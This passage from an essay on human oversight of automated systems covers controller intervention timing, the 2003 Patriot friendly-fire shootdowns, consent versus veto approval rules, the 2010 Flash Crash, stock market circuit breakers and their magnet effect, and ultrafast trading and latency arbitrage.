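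Dekker and Woods call the choice of when to intervene a *double bind*. A controller who intervenes early has little evidence, must restrict many aircraft because it isn't yet clear which are in danger, and has to justify the delays. Waiting shows which aircraft are in danger, but it leaves less time to instruct them, and the controller may have to take over in the middle of an emergency. Experience may not settle when to intervene, because a successful early intervention removes the evidence of whether it was necessary.

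This small, exploratory study used still pictures and set no time limit, so it can't show how often controllers would intervene too late. But the group failed to agree even without time pressure, which makes that result more striking.

An automatic alarm may not solve the problem, because someone has to choose how early it sounds. Suppose software predicts that two aircraft will pass too close to each other. If it warns ten minutes ahead, a controller might get fifty alarms for every five real conflicts, because most pilots will turn or climb in the meantime, and she has to hurry through them all. If it warns two minutes ahead, she might get six alarms for the same five conflicts, but she has to hurry because she has only two minutes to understand each one and radio instructions.

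Whoever sets the threshold makes this trade-off beforehand, without seeing the particular case. A threshold is also a poor guide to whether help is needed, because software can measure the distance between two aircraft far more easily than it can tell whether their pilots have the situation under control.

Dekker and Woods recommend that the machine continuously show how hard it is working to keep things under control, so that the supervisor can look into a problem before it becomes urgent. Olson describes an accident that shows why this could help. After an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747, the autopilot held the wings level with more and more force, but the crew could not easily see how much force it was using. When they switched the autopilot off, the control inputs they needed surprised them, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they regained control.

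### Patriot missiles in 2003

The Patriot, an American air defence system, can be set so that an operator's silence counts as either refusal or consent. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, warned the Army in the 1990s about relying on automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive so fast that operators need far more help than semi-automatic mode gives them.

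During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units fired on nine enemy ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's identification system, got no reply and launched a missile. The Tornado's identification system was probably faulty, and the battery had not loaded one set of identification codes. The battery also had no direct link to headquarters because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

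If the Patriot crew had done nothing, the Tornado would have survived, and the change in its flight path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it. But the crew believed that a missile was coming at them, so waiting looked like the most dangerous option. Their training had also taught them to react quickly and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that American investigators concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense".

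Accounts differ on how much the crew decided. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, attribute the friendly-fire incidents to the automatic mode and put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds. According to the British inquiry, the crew launched the missile itself within about a minute. The inquiry's account is probably the better one for this case because it drew on witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder. If so, requiring a human decision did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down.

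After this loss, Hawley writes, commanders wanted a "second look" before any shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This in effect replaced a veto with a requirement for consent, because nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

Days later, radar interference made the Patriot system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order unintentionally authorised a shot, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it.

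An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and doubts that the crew knew they had hit an aircraft. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that US Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

The Air Force then required its specific authorisation for every Patriot shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get it, so in Hawley's view the new rule "took Patriot out of the fight". No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the rule might have caused.

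Blocking unanswered proposals might have done great harm. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights during the war, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile that Patriot engaged. Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000, but enemy missiles were so rare that friendly aircraft made up two of its eleven targets. If the same share of unanswered proposals were mistaken, blocking them would be the better choice under the formula above only if shooting down a friendly aircraft was more than four and a half times as bad as letting a ballistic missile through. In a heavy missile attack, a larger share of the targets would be real, and the case for automatic fire would be stronger.

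The Board accepted that heavy attacks would call for a largely automatic system, but judged such a system poorly suited to the war in Iraq and recommended more operator control. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, agreed, but added that an operator who accepts the machine's recommendation uncritically is not in control. Official inquiries had criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. An operator trained this way could give the same answer whether the system was largely automatic or under more operator control.

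### Does requiring an explicit yes solve the problem?

The argument for consent can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. If a machine can't act without a person's yes, an approver who is late or absent can't let a harmful action through.
2. Approvers say yes only to proposals that they have checked.
3. Approvers who check a proposal usually recognise a harmful one.
4. Waiting for approval does less harm than the actions that approvers stop.
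5. Therefore, requiring an explicit yes prevents most harmful actions at an acceptable cost.

If silence counts as refusal, an absent approver can do no damage as long as everyone knows what counts as a yes. The officer who readied the launchers did not know. The harm from waiting ranges from almost none for a dead account to a missile hitting a city. The Boeing pilots show that even experts can check a proposal and miss what is wrong with it.

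The usual objection to requiring approval is that people approve what they have not had time to check. Cigna's doctors, for example, signed denials in batches of fifty. If an approver always says yes, level 5, where the system acts only with approval, has the same result as level 6, where it acts unless someone vetoes it in time, with nobody there to veto. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) includes a level at which the user is an "approver", and lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question.

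Time pressure may not be the main cause of such approvals. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* compared people's accuracy before and after they received help from an automated face recognition system. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44 percent under high time pressure, 45 percent under medium pressure and 31 percent under low pressure. These differences were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of time pressure. But it suggests that many people follow an automated system when it is wrong, even if they aren't in much of a hurry.

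The best reply is that consent only has to work better than a veto. An approver who has no time to check a proposal also has no time to find a reason to veto it, but if her consent is required, she can block it by not answering. With a ten-second deadline, the hosting company's engineer had no time to judge ten of the harmful deletions. If she approved half of those unchecked, five would run, compared with all ten under a veto rule.

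This advantage shrinks as the approver accepts more proposals without looking, and it vanishes if she approves everything. The company would then also have a record of her approvals, which could make it look as though somebody had checked the proposals. Whether she leaves a proposal unanswered depends partly on how she is treated when she does. Cigna, for example, tracked how fast its doctors worked, and the Army taught Patriot crews to engage early. An organisation that wants consent to protect anyone has to let its approvers leave proposals unanswered without penalty, and accept the delays.

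## Market halts: stopping everyone when prices move too far

An approver who withholds consent blocks one proposal. On a stock exchange, thousands of programs trade with one another without asking anybody, and trading continues unless somebody stops it. A halt makes stopping the default for the whole market, even if nobody has noticed a problem.

American regulators rewrote their rules for halting trading after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour.

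### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

The crash began in Chicago, in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract traded on the CME exchange. Its price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to protect themselves against a fall. Staff at two American regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, reconstructed the afternoon in a final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

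At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when worries about Greek government debt had already pushed prices down, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, but these firms rarely hold on to what they buy.

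From 2:41 the fast firms were selling too. The fund's program was set to sell a share of the trading volume, so it sold faster as trading grew heavier, and the E-mini fell about 3 percent in four minutes. By 2:45:13 hardly anyone else wanted to buy, and the fast firms were largely trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

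At 2:45:28, a safeguard called stop logic kept CME's computers from matching E-mini orders for five seconds. Stop logic exists because of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), stop logic pauses trading when the waiting stop orders would move the E-mini's price outside a six-point range. A year later, CME's chief operating officer, Durkin, said in his speech *Flash Crash Conference* that the last six points of the fall had taken five milliseconds.

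CME continued to accept orders during the pause. Trading resumed three quarters of a point higher, and over the next three minutes the price rose more than 40 points, or almost 4 percent. It rose even though the mutual fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares, which trade on other exchanges, kept falling. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved too sharply, so that staff could check the data and decide whether to continue. Some firms came back offering worse prices, and others stayed out. In some shares, the only offers left were "stub quotes", which dealers post at absurd prices, such as one cent, to meet a duty to quote prices. Nobody intends to trade at them, but the exchanges' computers matched sell orders with them anyway. According to CME Group, shares in the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble and the consultancy Accenture reached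 their lowest prices about two minutes after the futures had begun to recover. Accenture's shares, worth about $40 that afternoon, sold for one cent.

In this second collapse, about 86 percent of securities never fell 10 percent or more below their 2:40 price. But by 3 p.m. more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, had taken place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed. About 70 percent of the securities that fell that far were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

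The cancellations undid the worst trades, but the cutoff was arbitrary. Someone who had sold at a 61 percent loss recovered everything, and someone whose loss was 59 percent got nothing back. Durkin adds that a cancellation can hurt a firm that has traded on two exchanges. If a firm buys a share for $10 on one exchange and sells it for $30 on another, and only the purchase is cancelled, the firm has to deliver a share it doesn't have. He would rather correct the price of a bad trade than cancel it.

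### What the five seconds restored

A trader can react within five seconds but can hardly judge what has happened in the market. Drivers in the take-over experiments needed more than half that time, on average, just to take back control of a car. A trader would also have had to work out why the price had fallen and whether it had fallen too far. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause (CME Group, 2010), but few people can have thought much before doing so.

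Five seconds is plenty of time for a program that responds within microseconds, but too short for a person to judge what is happening. The pause interrupted the chain of stop orders and let new offers to buy build up instead of meeting the next sale at once. The final report found that selling pressure eased and interest in buying grew during those seconds.

It is harder to establish how much of the recovery the pause caused. CME runs the safeguard and had an interest in praising it, and nobody can test what would have happened that afternoon without the pause. Still, the price had been falling for most of 13 minutes and began to recover within seconds of the pause, so coincidence seems unlikely.

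Elsewhere that afternoon, people did have time to judge, and it made matters worse. When a trading firm stopped its own programs, its staff had minutes to decide what to do. That was sensible for each firm, but trading continued without them, and the remaining sell orders were matched with one-cent quotes. If trading in those shares had stopped for everyone, nobody could have sold Accenture for a cent while the usual buyers were deciding. Within two weeks, the CFTC and SEC staff expected exchanges to propose pauses in individual shares, so that both people and programs would have time to return.

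### The present American rules

A system called "limit up-limit down" sets a moving price band for individual shares. A computer calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes and sets limits above and below it. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* reports that the rules approved in 2012 set these limits 5 percent from the average for shares in the main indexes and 10 percent for most others, with wider bands around the opening and close. A later amendment removed the extra width at the opening.

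If a large company's shares have averaged $100, they may trade only between $95 and $105. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes, according to Charles Schwab's *What Are Stock Market Circuit Breakers?*. The exchange that lists the share then reopens trading with an auction, which collects orders and matches them all at one price.

Because the band follows the price, it stops only sudden falls. A share that steadily loses 4 percent every five minutes never gets 5 percent below its recent average, so it would fall almost 40 percent in an hour without a pause. That may be the right result if the company has just lost its main customer, since the price ought to fall and people have had an hour to respond.

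Market-wide halts cover all shares and depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made the current rules permanent after a ten-year trial. If the index closed at 7,000 yesterday, they work as follows today:

| Fall since the last close | Index reaches | Effect |
|---|---|---|
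| 7 percent | 6,510 | Trading stops for 15 minutes if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13 percent | 6,090 | Trading stops for 15 minutes if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20 percent | 5,600 | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

If the index reaches 6,510 at 11:00, exchanges stop trading and may start reopening shares at 11:15. If the index then recovers to 6,600 and drops to 6,510 again, trading continues, because the 7 percent halt can happen only once a day. The next halt comes at 6,090. If the index first reaches 6,510 at 3:30, trading continues so that the market can close normally at 4:00.

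The rules halt trading only when prices fall, although a trader who has bet on a fall can lose money just as quickly when prices rise. On 9 April 2025, the S&P 500 rose by 9.5 percent after President Trump suspended many new tariffs, and the exchanges stayed open.

Fifteen minutes is long enough for a fund manager to read the news, telephone a colleague and withdraw an order, none of which she could do in CME's five-second pause. But she can refuse only her own trades, and she has no say in whether the market halts or when it reopens.

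The main recent change is the SEC's 2026 approval of single-share price bands for overnight trading, to be introduced in phases. Some exchanges plan to trade shares overnight, from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*. Members of the LULD Plan, the body that runs the bands, will first collect data on night trading and then use it to design new protections. PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Add Safety Bands for After-Hours Stock Swings* (2026) reports that the members expected preparations for the longer hours to begin on 6 December 2026. For daytime trading, the LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate the bands.

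Futures already trade through the night. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a limit of 7 percent in either direction for S&P 500 futures overnight, and a two-minute pause if the price moves by more than 3.5 percent within an hour. A pause at three in the morning may give people much less chance to respond than one at noon, because fewer traders are at their desks.

### August 2015, January 2016 and March 2020

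On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a slump in China. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, so traders struggled to value ETFs that held them. Some ETFs fell much further than the shares they held and repeatedly hit their price bands. Bourgaize Murray, in *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday*, cites a press count of more than 1,200 paused shares and funds. The SEC's staff later counted 1,278 pauses in only 471 securities, an average of nearly three each.

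These pauses gave people time, but they also slowed the recovery in prices. Suppose panic selling has pushed a fund worth $100 down to $70, and its price can rise by no more than 10 percent before the next pause. On the way back to $100, it hits limits at about $77, $85 and $93, and may stop for five minutes at each. During each pause, anyone who uses the fund to offset other risks can't trade it. Markets Media describes this problem and the SEC's later move to amend the rules. The amended rules let the listing exchange extend a pause in five-minute steps when buy and sell orders remain badly out of balance, and require other exchanges to wait for it to reopen trading.

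China's first rule for halting its whole stock market lasted four trading days in January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index fell by 5 percent in the early afternoon. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the index reached the second limit about seven minutes later. On 7 January the index reached the first limit within 15 minutes of the opening and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. That evening the authorities suspended the rule, and a spokesman for the securities regulator said that its harm had outweighed its benefits.

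The index rose by about 2 percent the next day, which seemed to support the decision. But Chinese shares fell heavily again later in January without any halts, so the rule can't have been the only reason for selling. The rule's weak point was that after the first, short halt, a further fall of just two percentage points would close the market, so anyone who still wanted to sell had good reason to do so at once.

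The American limits in March 2020 were further apart. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell by 7 percent on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index fell further after each reopening, to lows of 8.0, 9.6, 12.2 and 9.8 percent below the previous close, but it never reached the next limit of 13 percent.

The MWCB Working Group, made up of exchanges and industry advisers, concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and done no apparent harm, but found the evidence that they had calmed the market inconclusive. Three of the four halts came at or near the opening, one of them a second after it, so there was little or no earlier trading that day for comparison. Volatility fell after the halts, but it usually falls as the morning goes on. Some shares became more volatile after reopening.

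The SEC's reading is the more careful one. The record does show that people used the time. On each of the four days, the exchanges opened a conference call before the halt began and kept it open until every share had reopened. Regulators and the staff of other markets were on the alert list. They were coordinating a halt that the rule already required, but they would have been there to deal with any problem in the reopening.

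### The sell-offs of 2025 and 2026

After new tariffs were announced in April 2025, the S&P 500 lost 4.8 percent on 3 April and 6.0 percent on 4 April, and neither fall was large enough to trigger the American market-wide halt. On 7 April, Hong Kong's main index fell 13 percent. Hong Kong had pauses for individual shares but no halt for its whole share market, and trading continued. Investors there had all day to decide, so a halt might not have changed much.

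South Korea has used halts far more often. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), trading stops for 20 minutes when the main index, the KOSPI, has been down more than 8 percent for over a minute. A ten-minute auction follows. The same happens at 15 percent, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. A milder measure, the "sidecar", temporarily restricts program trading but lets other traders continue.

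On the morning of 28 July 2026, the KOSPI fell by 8 percent, after a sidecar had already come into force, and the exchange halted trading. It halted trading again the next day. *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (Korea Times, 2026) calls this the eighth halt, though press counts differ slightly. *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (Silva, 2026) describes another on 15 October, which also covered the KOSDAQ, the market for smaller companies.

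A second fall the next day doesn't prove that the first halt failed. Investors were worried about how much technology companies were spending on AI, and after 20 minutes to think, they may well have still wanted to sell. But halts this frequent may change how traders behave, because traders learn to expect them. American exchanges had far less experience with halts. When the SEC reviewed the rules in 2022, the S&P 500 had fallen by 7 percent during a trading day only 16 times since 1962.

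Cryptocurrency exchanges have no market-wide halt. On Friday 10 October 2025, shortly before 5 p.m. in New York, President Trump announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. The American stock market had already closed for the weekend, but cryptocurrencies trade at all hours. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller coins lost far more.

Much of the selling was automatic. Many traders had borrowed to increase their bets and put up other assets as security. When a trader's security becomes too small, the exchange closes her position by selling what she holds, which lowers the price and can trigger more closures. The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of these forced closures within 24 hours. A borrower can often prevent a closure by adding security, but only if she notices in time and can get the money, which is difficult on a Friday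 evening when the banks are shut.

Prices also diverged between exchanges. A token called USDe, which is meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, but stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance later paid about $283 million to users who lost money because of such price gaps.

A halt across all exchanges would have given borrowers time to add collateral and dealers time to compare prices. A halt on only one exchange could have left its customers unable to trade while the price kept falling elsewhere. Bitcoin recovered part of its loss within hours without any halt, much as shares did in 2010. The recovery did not help people whose positions the exchanges had already closed, and nobody cancelled their trades.

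### The magnet effect

A halt gives people time once it starts, but the prospect of one may leave them less time beforehand. If traders expect trading to stop at a certain price, they may hurry to sell first, and their sales push the price towards that limit. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). A trader with a large holding prefers to sell it in stages, because a big order moves the price against her. If a halt might come between two stages, waiting is risky, so she sells more at the start. When the price is near the limit that triggers a halt, this makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

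Invented numbers show how the choice changes. Suppose that selling everything now costs a trader $10,000, because her order depresses the price, while selling in two halves costs $2,500 each. If a halt catches her with the second half unsold, she expects to lose $20,000 on it instead. With *p* as the chance of a halt, selling in halves costs on average

*2,500 + (1 − p) × 2,500 + p × 20,000 = 5,000 + 17,500p*

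This is more than $10,000 when *p* is above 29 percent, so she then does better to sell everything immediately. A longer closure lowers that threshold. If being shut out until the next morning would cost her $70,000, she should sell everything immediately when the chance of a closure is above about 7 percent. Other sellers face the same choice at the same moment, and each one who sells immediately makes a halt more likely for the rest.

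Borrowing can produce a similar rush. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues model a market in which optimists borrow from pessimists to buy shares. Optimists can normally limit their debt by selling as prices fall, but they can't sell during a halt, so they have to cut their borrowing before one. This leaves the pessimists to set the price. In the model, volatility rises steeply as prices approach the limit. Even so, a halt can leave investors better off overall if much of the trading it prevents comes from mistaken beliefs.

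Experiments support part of the theory. *An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (2001), by Lucy Ackert, Bryan Church and Narayanan Jayaraman, describes nine laboratory markets, some with no interruptions, some with temporary halts and some with closures. Participants brought their trades forward when they faced a closure, as Subrahmanyam predicted. The theory allows for this rush to do damage, but prices ended up no further from the asset's true value than in markets without a closure.

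Studies of real markets disagree about the magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they near a limit. A study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange by David Cho and colleagues (2003) found the effect near the daily upper limit, but only weak evidence of it near the lower one. This fits poorly with the view that the effect is mainly panic selling. In Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into an auction lasting a few minutes, David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect. Such a short auction is a minor inconvenience to traders, so they have little reason to rush to trade before it starts.

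The exchanges argued in their study of March 2020 that the index was not especially drawn toward the 7 and 13 percent limits. On 11 March it fell by 6.1 percent and recovered before reaching the first limit, and on 16 March it stopped falling less than a percentage point short of the second. So the limits don't always pull the index down to them, but they may still have a weaker pull. Nobody knows how fast the index would have fallen without the limits, and three of the halts came so early in the day that traders had little chance to rush to sell beforehand.

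A halt may also calm the market once it has begun, which is called a *cooling-off effect*. Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath tested this in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), using pauses in single shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The pauses tended to break a run of rising or falling prices and helped the market find a new price. But volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose afterwards. A pause can therefore help traders correct a mistake without calming the market.

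Computer simulations suggest another drawback. In *Market Stability vs. Market Resilience* (2019), Sandrine Jacob Leal and Mauro Napoletano simulated markets with fast and slow traders and tested several restraints, including halts. The measures that prevented flash crashes also slowed the recovery when a crash happened, because fast traders help prices recover as well as causing crashes.

The evidence makes a strong magnet effect plausible when a limit is close and the closure is long, as in China. The case for one is much weaker with a 15-minute halt at 7 percent. In 2016 an advisory group to the SEC cited China's experience and suggested raising the first American limit to 10 percent, but the SEC kept it at 7.

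### What a halt needs

The fall that triggers a halt has to remain a serious one as share prices change. When American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of 1987, they set the first limit at a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which was then 12 percent. By 1996 share prices had risen so much that 250 points was only 4.5 percent. The exchanges raised the limit to 350 points the following year, but they still had to halt trading twice on 27 October 1997, after falls of 4.5 and 7 percent that most of the industry thought unremarkable. They then switched to percentages and set the first limit at 10 percent, so the Flash Crash, which stopped at 9 percent, did not trigger a halt.

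A limit also has to measure the right thing. CME's stop logic tests for a chain of automatic sales, so it could pause the E-mini within milliseconds, when the fall in the index meant little by itself. The S&P 500 measures a general decline well but doesn't show its cause. A halt based on the index also misses one firm's faulty program, such as the one that nearly ruined Knight Capital in 2012, if the index barely moves. And a price jump that lasts less than a second ends before the share has spent the 15 seconds at its limit that trigger a pause, although the price band still prevents trades outside it.

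Someone also has to calculate the measure reliably. The company behind the S&P 500 runs the calculation in three separate data centres, but in 2022 it had no fully independent backup. The SEC welcomed the company's plan to have another organisation calculate the index as well.

A halt on one exchange can shift volatility to another. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in falling shares to let buyers return, while other exchanges kept trading as usual. Some people told CFTC and SEC staff that this had sent sell orders to trading venues with even fewer buyers. Others thought the slower trading had attracted buyers and softened the fall. Subrahmanyam's model allows for both effects, since a halt on the main exchange can calm prices there and make them more volatile on a smaller one.

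Linked markets therefore have to stop together. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) notes that some share-index futures have limits of 7, 13 and 20 percent, the same as the halts for shares. In March 2020 the exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. Although some 900,000 kinds of option also had to stop, only about 5,000 options trades went through after the four halts began, and the exchanges cancelled them.

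Durkin argues that if ten companies in an index are paused at different times, nobody knows what the index is worth, and traders who can't price it may withdraw. Events in August 2015 partly supported this, though CME sells index futures and had an interest in the argument. But without pauses in single shares, one could again fall to a cent while the index looked normal.

A halt can fail most easily when trading resumes. An auction is safer than switching trading back on because it gathers buyers and sellers before setting a price, so a single early sale can't start another slide. After March 2020, CME decided to restart its S&P 500 futures five minutes before the end of a market-wide halt, so traders can see what others think the market is worth before the share auctions begin. In China, the market reopened with the next limit two percentage points away, so everyone had to hurry again and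 the extra time to think did little good.

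## Trading faster than people can react, and the delays added to it

Some price jumps end long before a trading halt could begin. A share's price can drop sharply and start to recover within a fortieth of a second.

In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) searched the prices of many shares between 2006 and 2011 for jumps of this kind. They counted a fall as an *ultrafast event* if the price moved down at least ten times before moving up once and lost more than 0.8 percent, all in less than 1.5 seconds. Upward spikes had to meet the same conditions in reverse. They found 18,520 events, more than ten per trading day.

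### A market without people

Johnson and colleagues, who published a later version of this work in 2013, claim that markets enter a different regime at timescales shorter than human reaction time, where machines alone set prices instead of people and machines together.

The researchers' evidence comes from the sizes of the jumps. The sizes of events that lasted more than a second followed a power law, in which each doubling in size makes an event rarer by the same factor. The pattern broke down once they included events shorter than about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They suggest that the threshold is lower for crashes because most investors own shares and react to a fall as quickly as they can.

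They explain the change with a model of crowding. Each trader in the model watches the most recent price moves and follows whichever of its rules has worked best lately. A program that must act within milliseconds has time to consider only a few moves, so it has few rules to choose from. If the rules look at three moves, the model has 16 rules, and about 60 of 1,000 programs would share each one. With ten moves, it has 2,048, enough for every program to have a different rule.

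Crowding makes big jumps more likely. If 100 traders each buy or sell one share at random, most of the trades cancel out, and the typical imbalance is about 10 shares. If all 100 follow the same rule, the imbalance is 100 shares. The model can also produce a crash followed by a rebound without any outside news.

This shows that crowding could cause ultrafast events, but not that it did. Johnson and colleagues used price records that didn't identify the traders. They assumed that fast programs follow simple rules, but didn't observe the programs themselves. They accept that other explanations may fit the data.

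A laboratory experiment tested part of the idea more directly, because the researchers could set the speed of the trading robots. *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets* reports that when the robots acted faster than people can, people and robots traded with each other less than they would in a fully mixed market. This supports the claim that the two groups separate, though separation alone wouldn't make prices crash.

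### Thin order books

A single large order can also produce an ultrafast event. Suppose ten sellers each offer 100 shares, the first at $50.00, the next at $50.05, and so on up to $50.45. Someone who orders 1,000 shares at any price buys from all ten in turn. That one order produces ten recorded trades at rising prices and lifts the share price 0.9 percent almost at once.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found signs of this in 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008. In about 60 percent of them, one order moved the price by at least half a percent. Shares with gaps between the available prices were the most vulnerable. Goldman Sachs shares, whose order book had many empty price levels, had 124 events in 2008, while Apple shares, with a much fuller book, had nine.

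Braun and colleagues conclude that people could have caused many of the events. But their timestamps were accurate only to one second, and a program can also send a large order. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, put much of the blame on "sweep" orders, which can trade at successively worse prices on one exchange without waiting for that exchange to check the others.

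More recent data also point to thin order books. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) applied nearly the same definition to 100 heavily traded American shares in each year studied and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on 28 January, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on a fall had to buy shares as the price rose. Excluding those events, the increase is about twofold rather than almost threefold.

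Most events came soon after the main trading session opened or closed, when the order book holds fewer offers. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened beforehand, and the biggest price jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Henrichs and colleagues therefore think that traders cancel offers and leave gaps in the book, so the next order moves the price a long way, whether a person or a machine sends it.

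The widening gap is good evidence that the book thins out first, but it doesn't show why. Fast programs that follow similar rules might all cancel their orders at the same moment, and crowding would then be the deeper cause. Henrichs and colleagues couldn't check this because they had neither the full order book nor the traders' identities, and they don't rule out other mechanisms. Thin books still seem the more likely general explanation, because they account for the timing of the events and for the difference between Goldman Sachs and Apple.

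Whether a price jump comes from a large order or from hundreds of small ones, it is over, or nearly over, before a person can react, so nobody could step in halfway. The two causes call for different remedies. Someone can check the size of a large order before sending it, but if each small order is reasonable on its own, a reviewer would have no reason to refuse any of them.

### Why firms race

Much of this speed comes from a race between trading firms. Cramton, Budish and Shim, in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of exchanges, which process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. A firm can therefore make money by being first, even if every firm learns the same news at the same instant.

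Suppose a *market maker*, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, offers 1,000 shares of an S&P 500 fund at $100.00. The price of S&P 500 futures then jumps in Chicago, so each share is now worth $100.05. Whoever buys the 1,000 shares at the old price makes $50.

Ten equally fast firms see the jump. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, and the other nine try to buy. Each has one chance in ten of arriving first, so the market maker loses $50 nine times out of ten, or $45 on average. Each of the others gains $5 on average. Economists call this *latency arbitrage*, or sniping.

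The market maker has to recover its losses from ordinary customers. It needs $45 per race to break even and another $5 to match what it could make by sniping, for a total of $50. If it serves 100 customers between races, each pays an extra 50 cents.

Now suppose one of the snipers buys a faster connection and wins every race. Its average gain per race rises from $5 to $50. With 500 races a day, it earns an extra $22,500 a day, so it would pay a lot for the connection. Once all ten firms have bought the same connection, each is back to one chance in ten but now has to pay for the connection. A firm that gave it up alone would lose races to the other nine.

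The real prizes are smaller but frequent. Aquilina and colleagues, who measured the microsecond leads in London, counted an average of 537 races a day in each of the 100 largest shares, or about one a minute. These races made up 22 percent of trading volume. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the trade was losing money one second later. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the first loser's but still won because the exchange's computers take varying amounts of time to process a message.

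These races added about £53 to the cost of trading £1 million of shares outside them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent. They put the sums at stake in the world's share markets at around $5 billion a year, though they extrapolated this from nine weeks of trading in one country in 2015. They say the cost is too small for ordinary savers to worry about.

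### Auctions and speed bumps

Cramton and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price, much as it does when it reopens trading in a share after a halt.

In the example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel its quote before the next auction. If it failed, the nine snipers would have to outbid one another, pushing the price to about $100.05 and leaving them no profit. A firm with a 10-microsecond lead would benefit only if the auction fell within those 10 microseconds, which would happen in about one race in 10,000.

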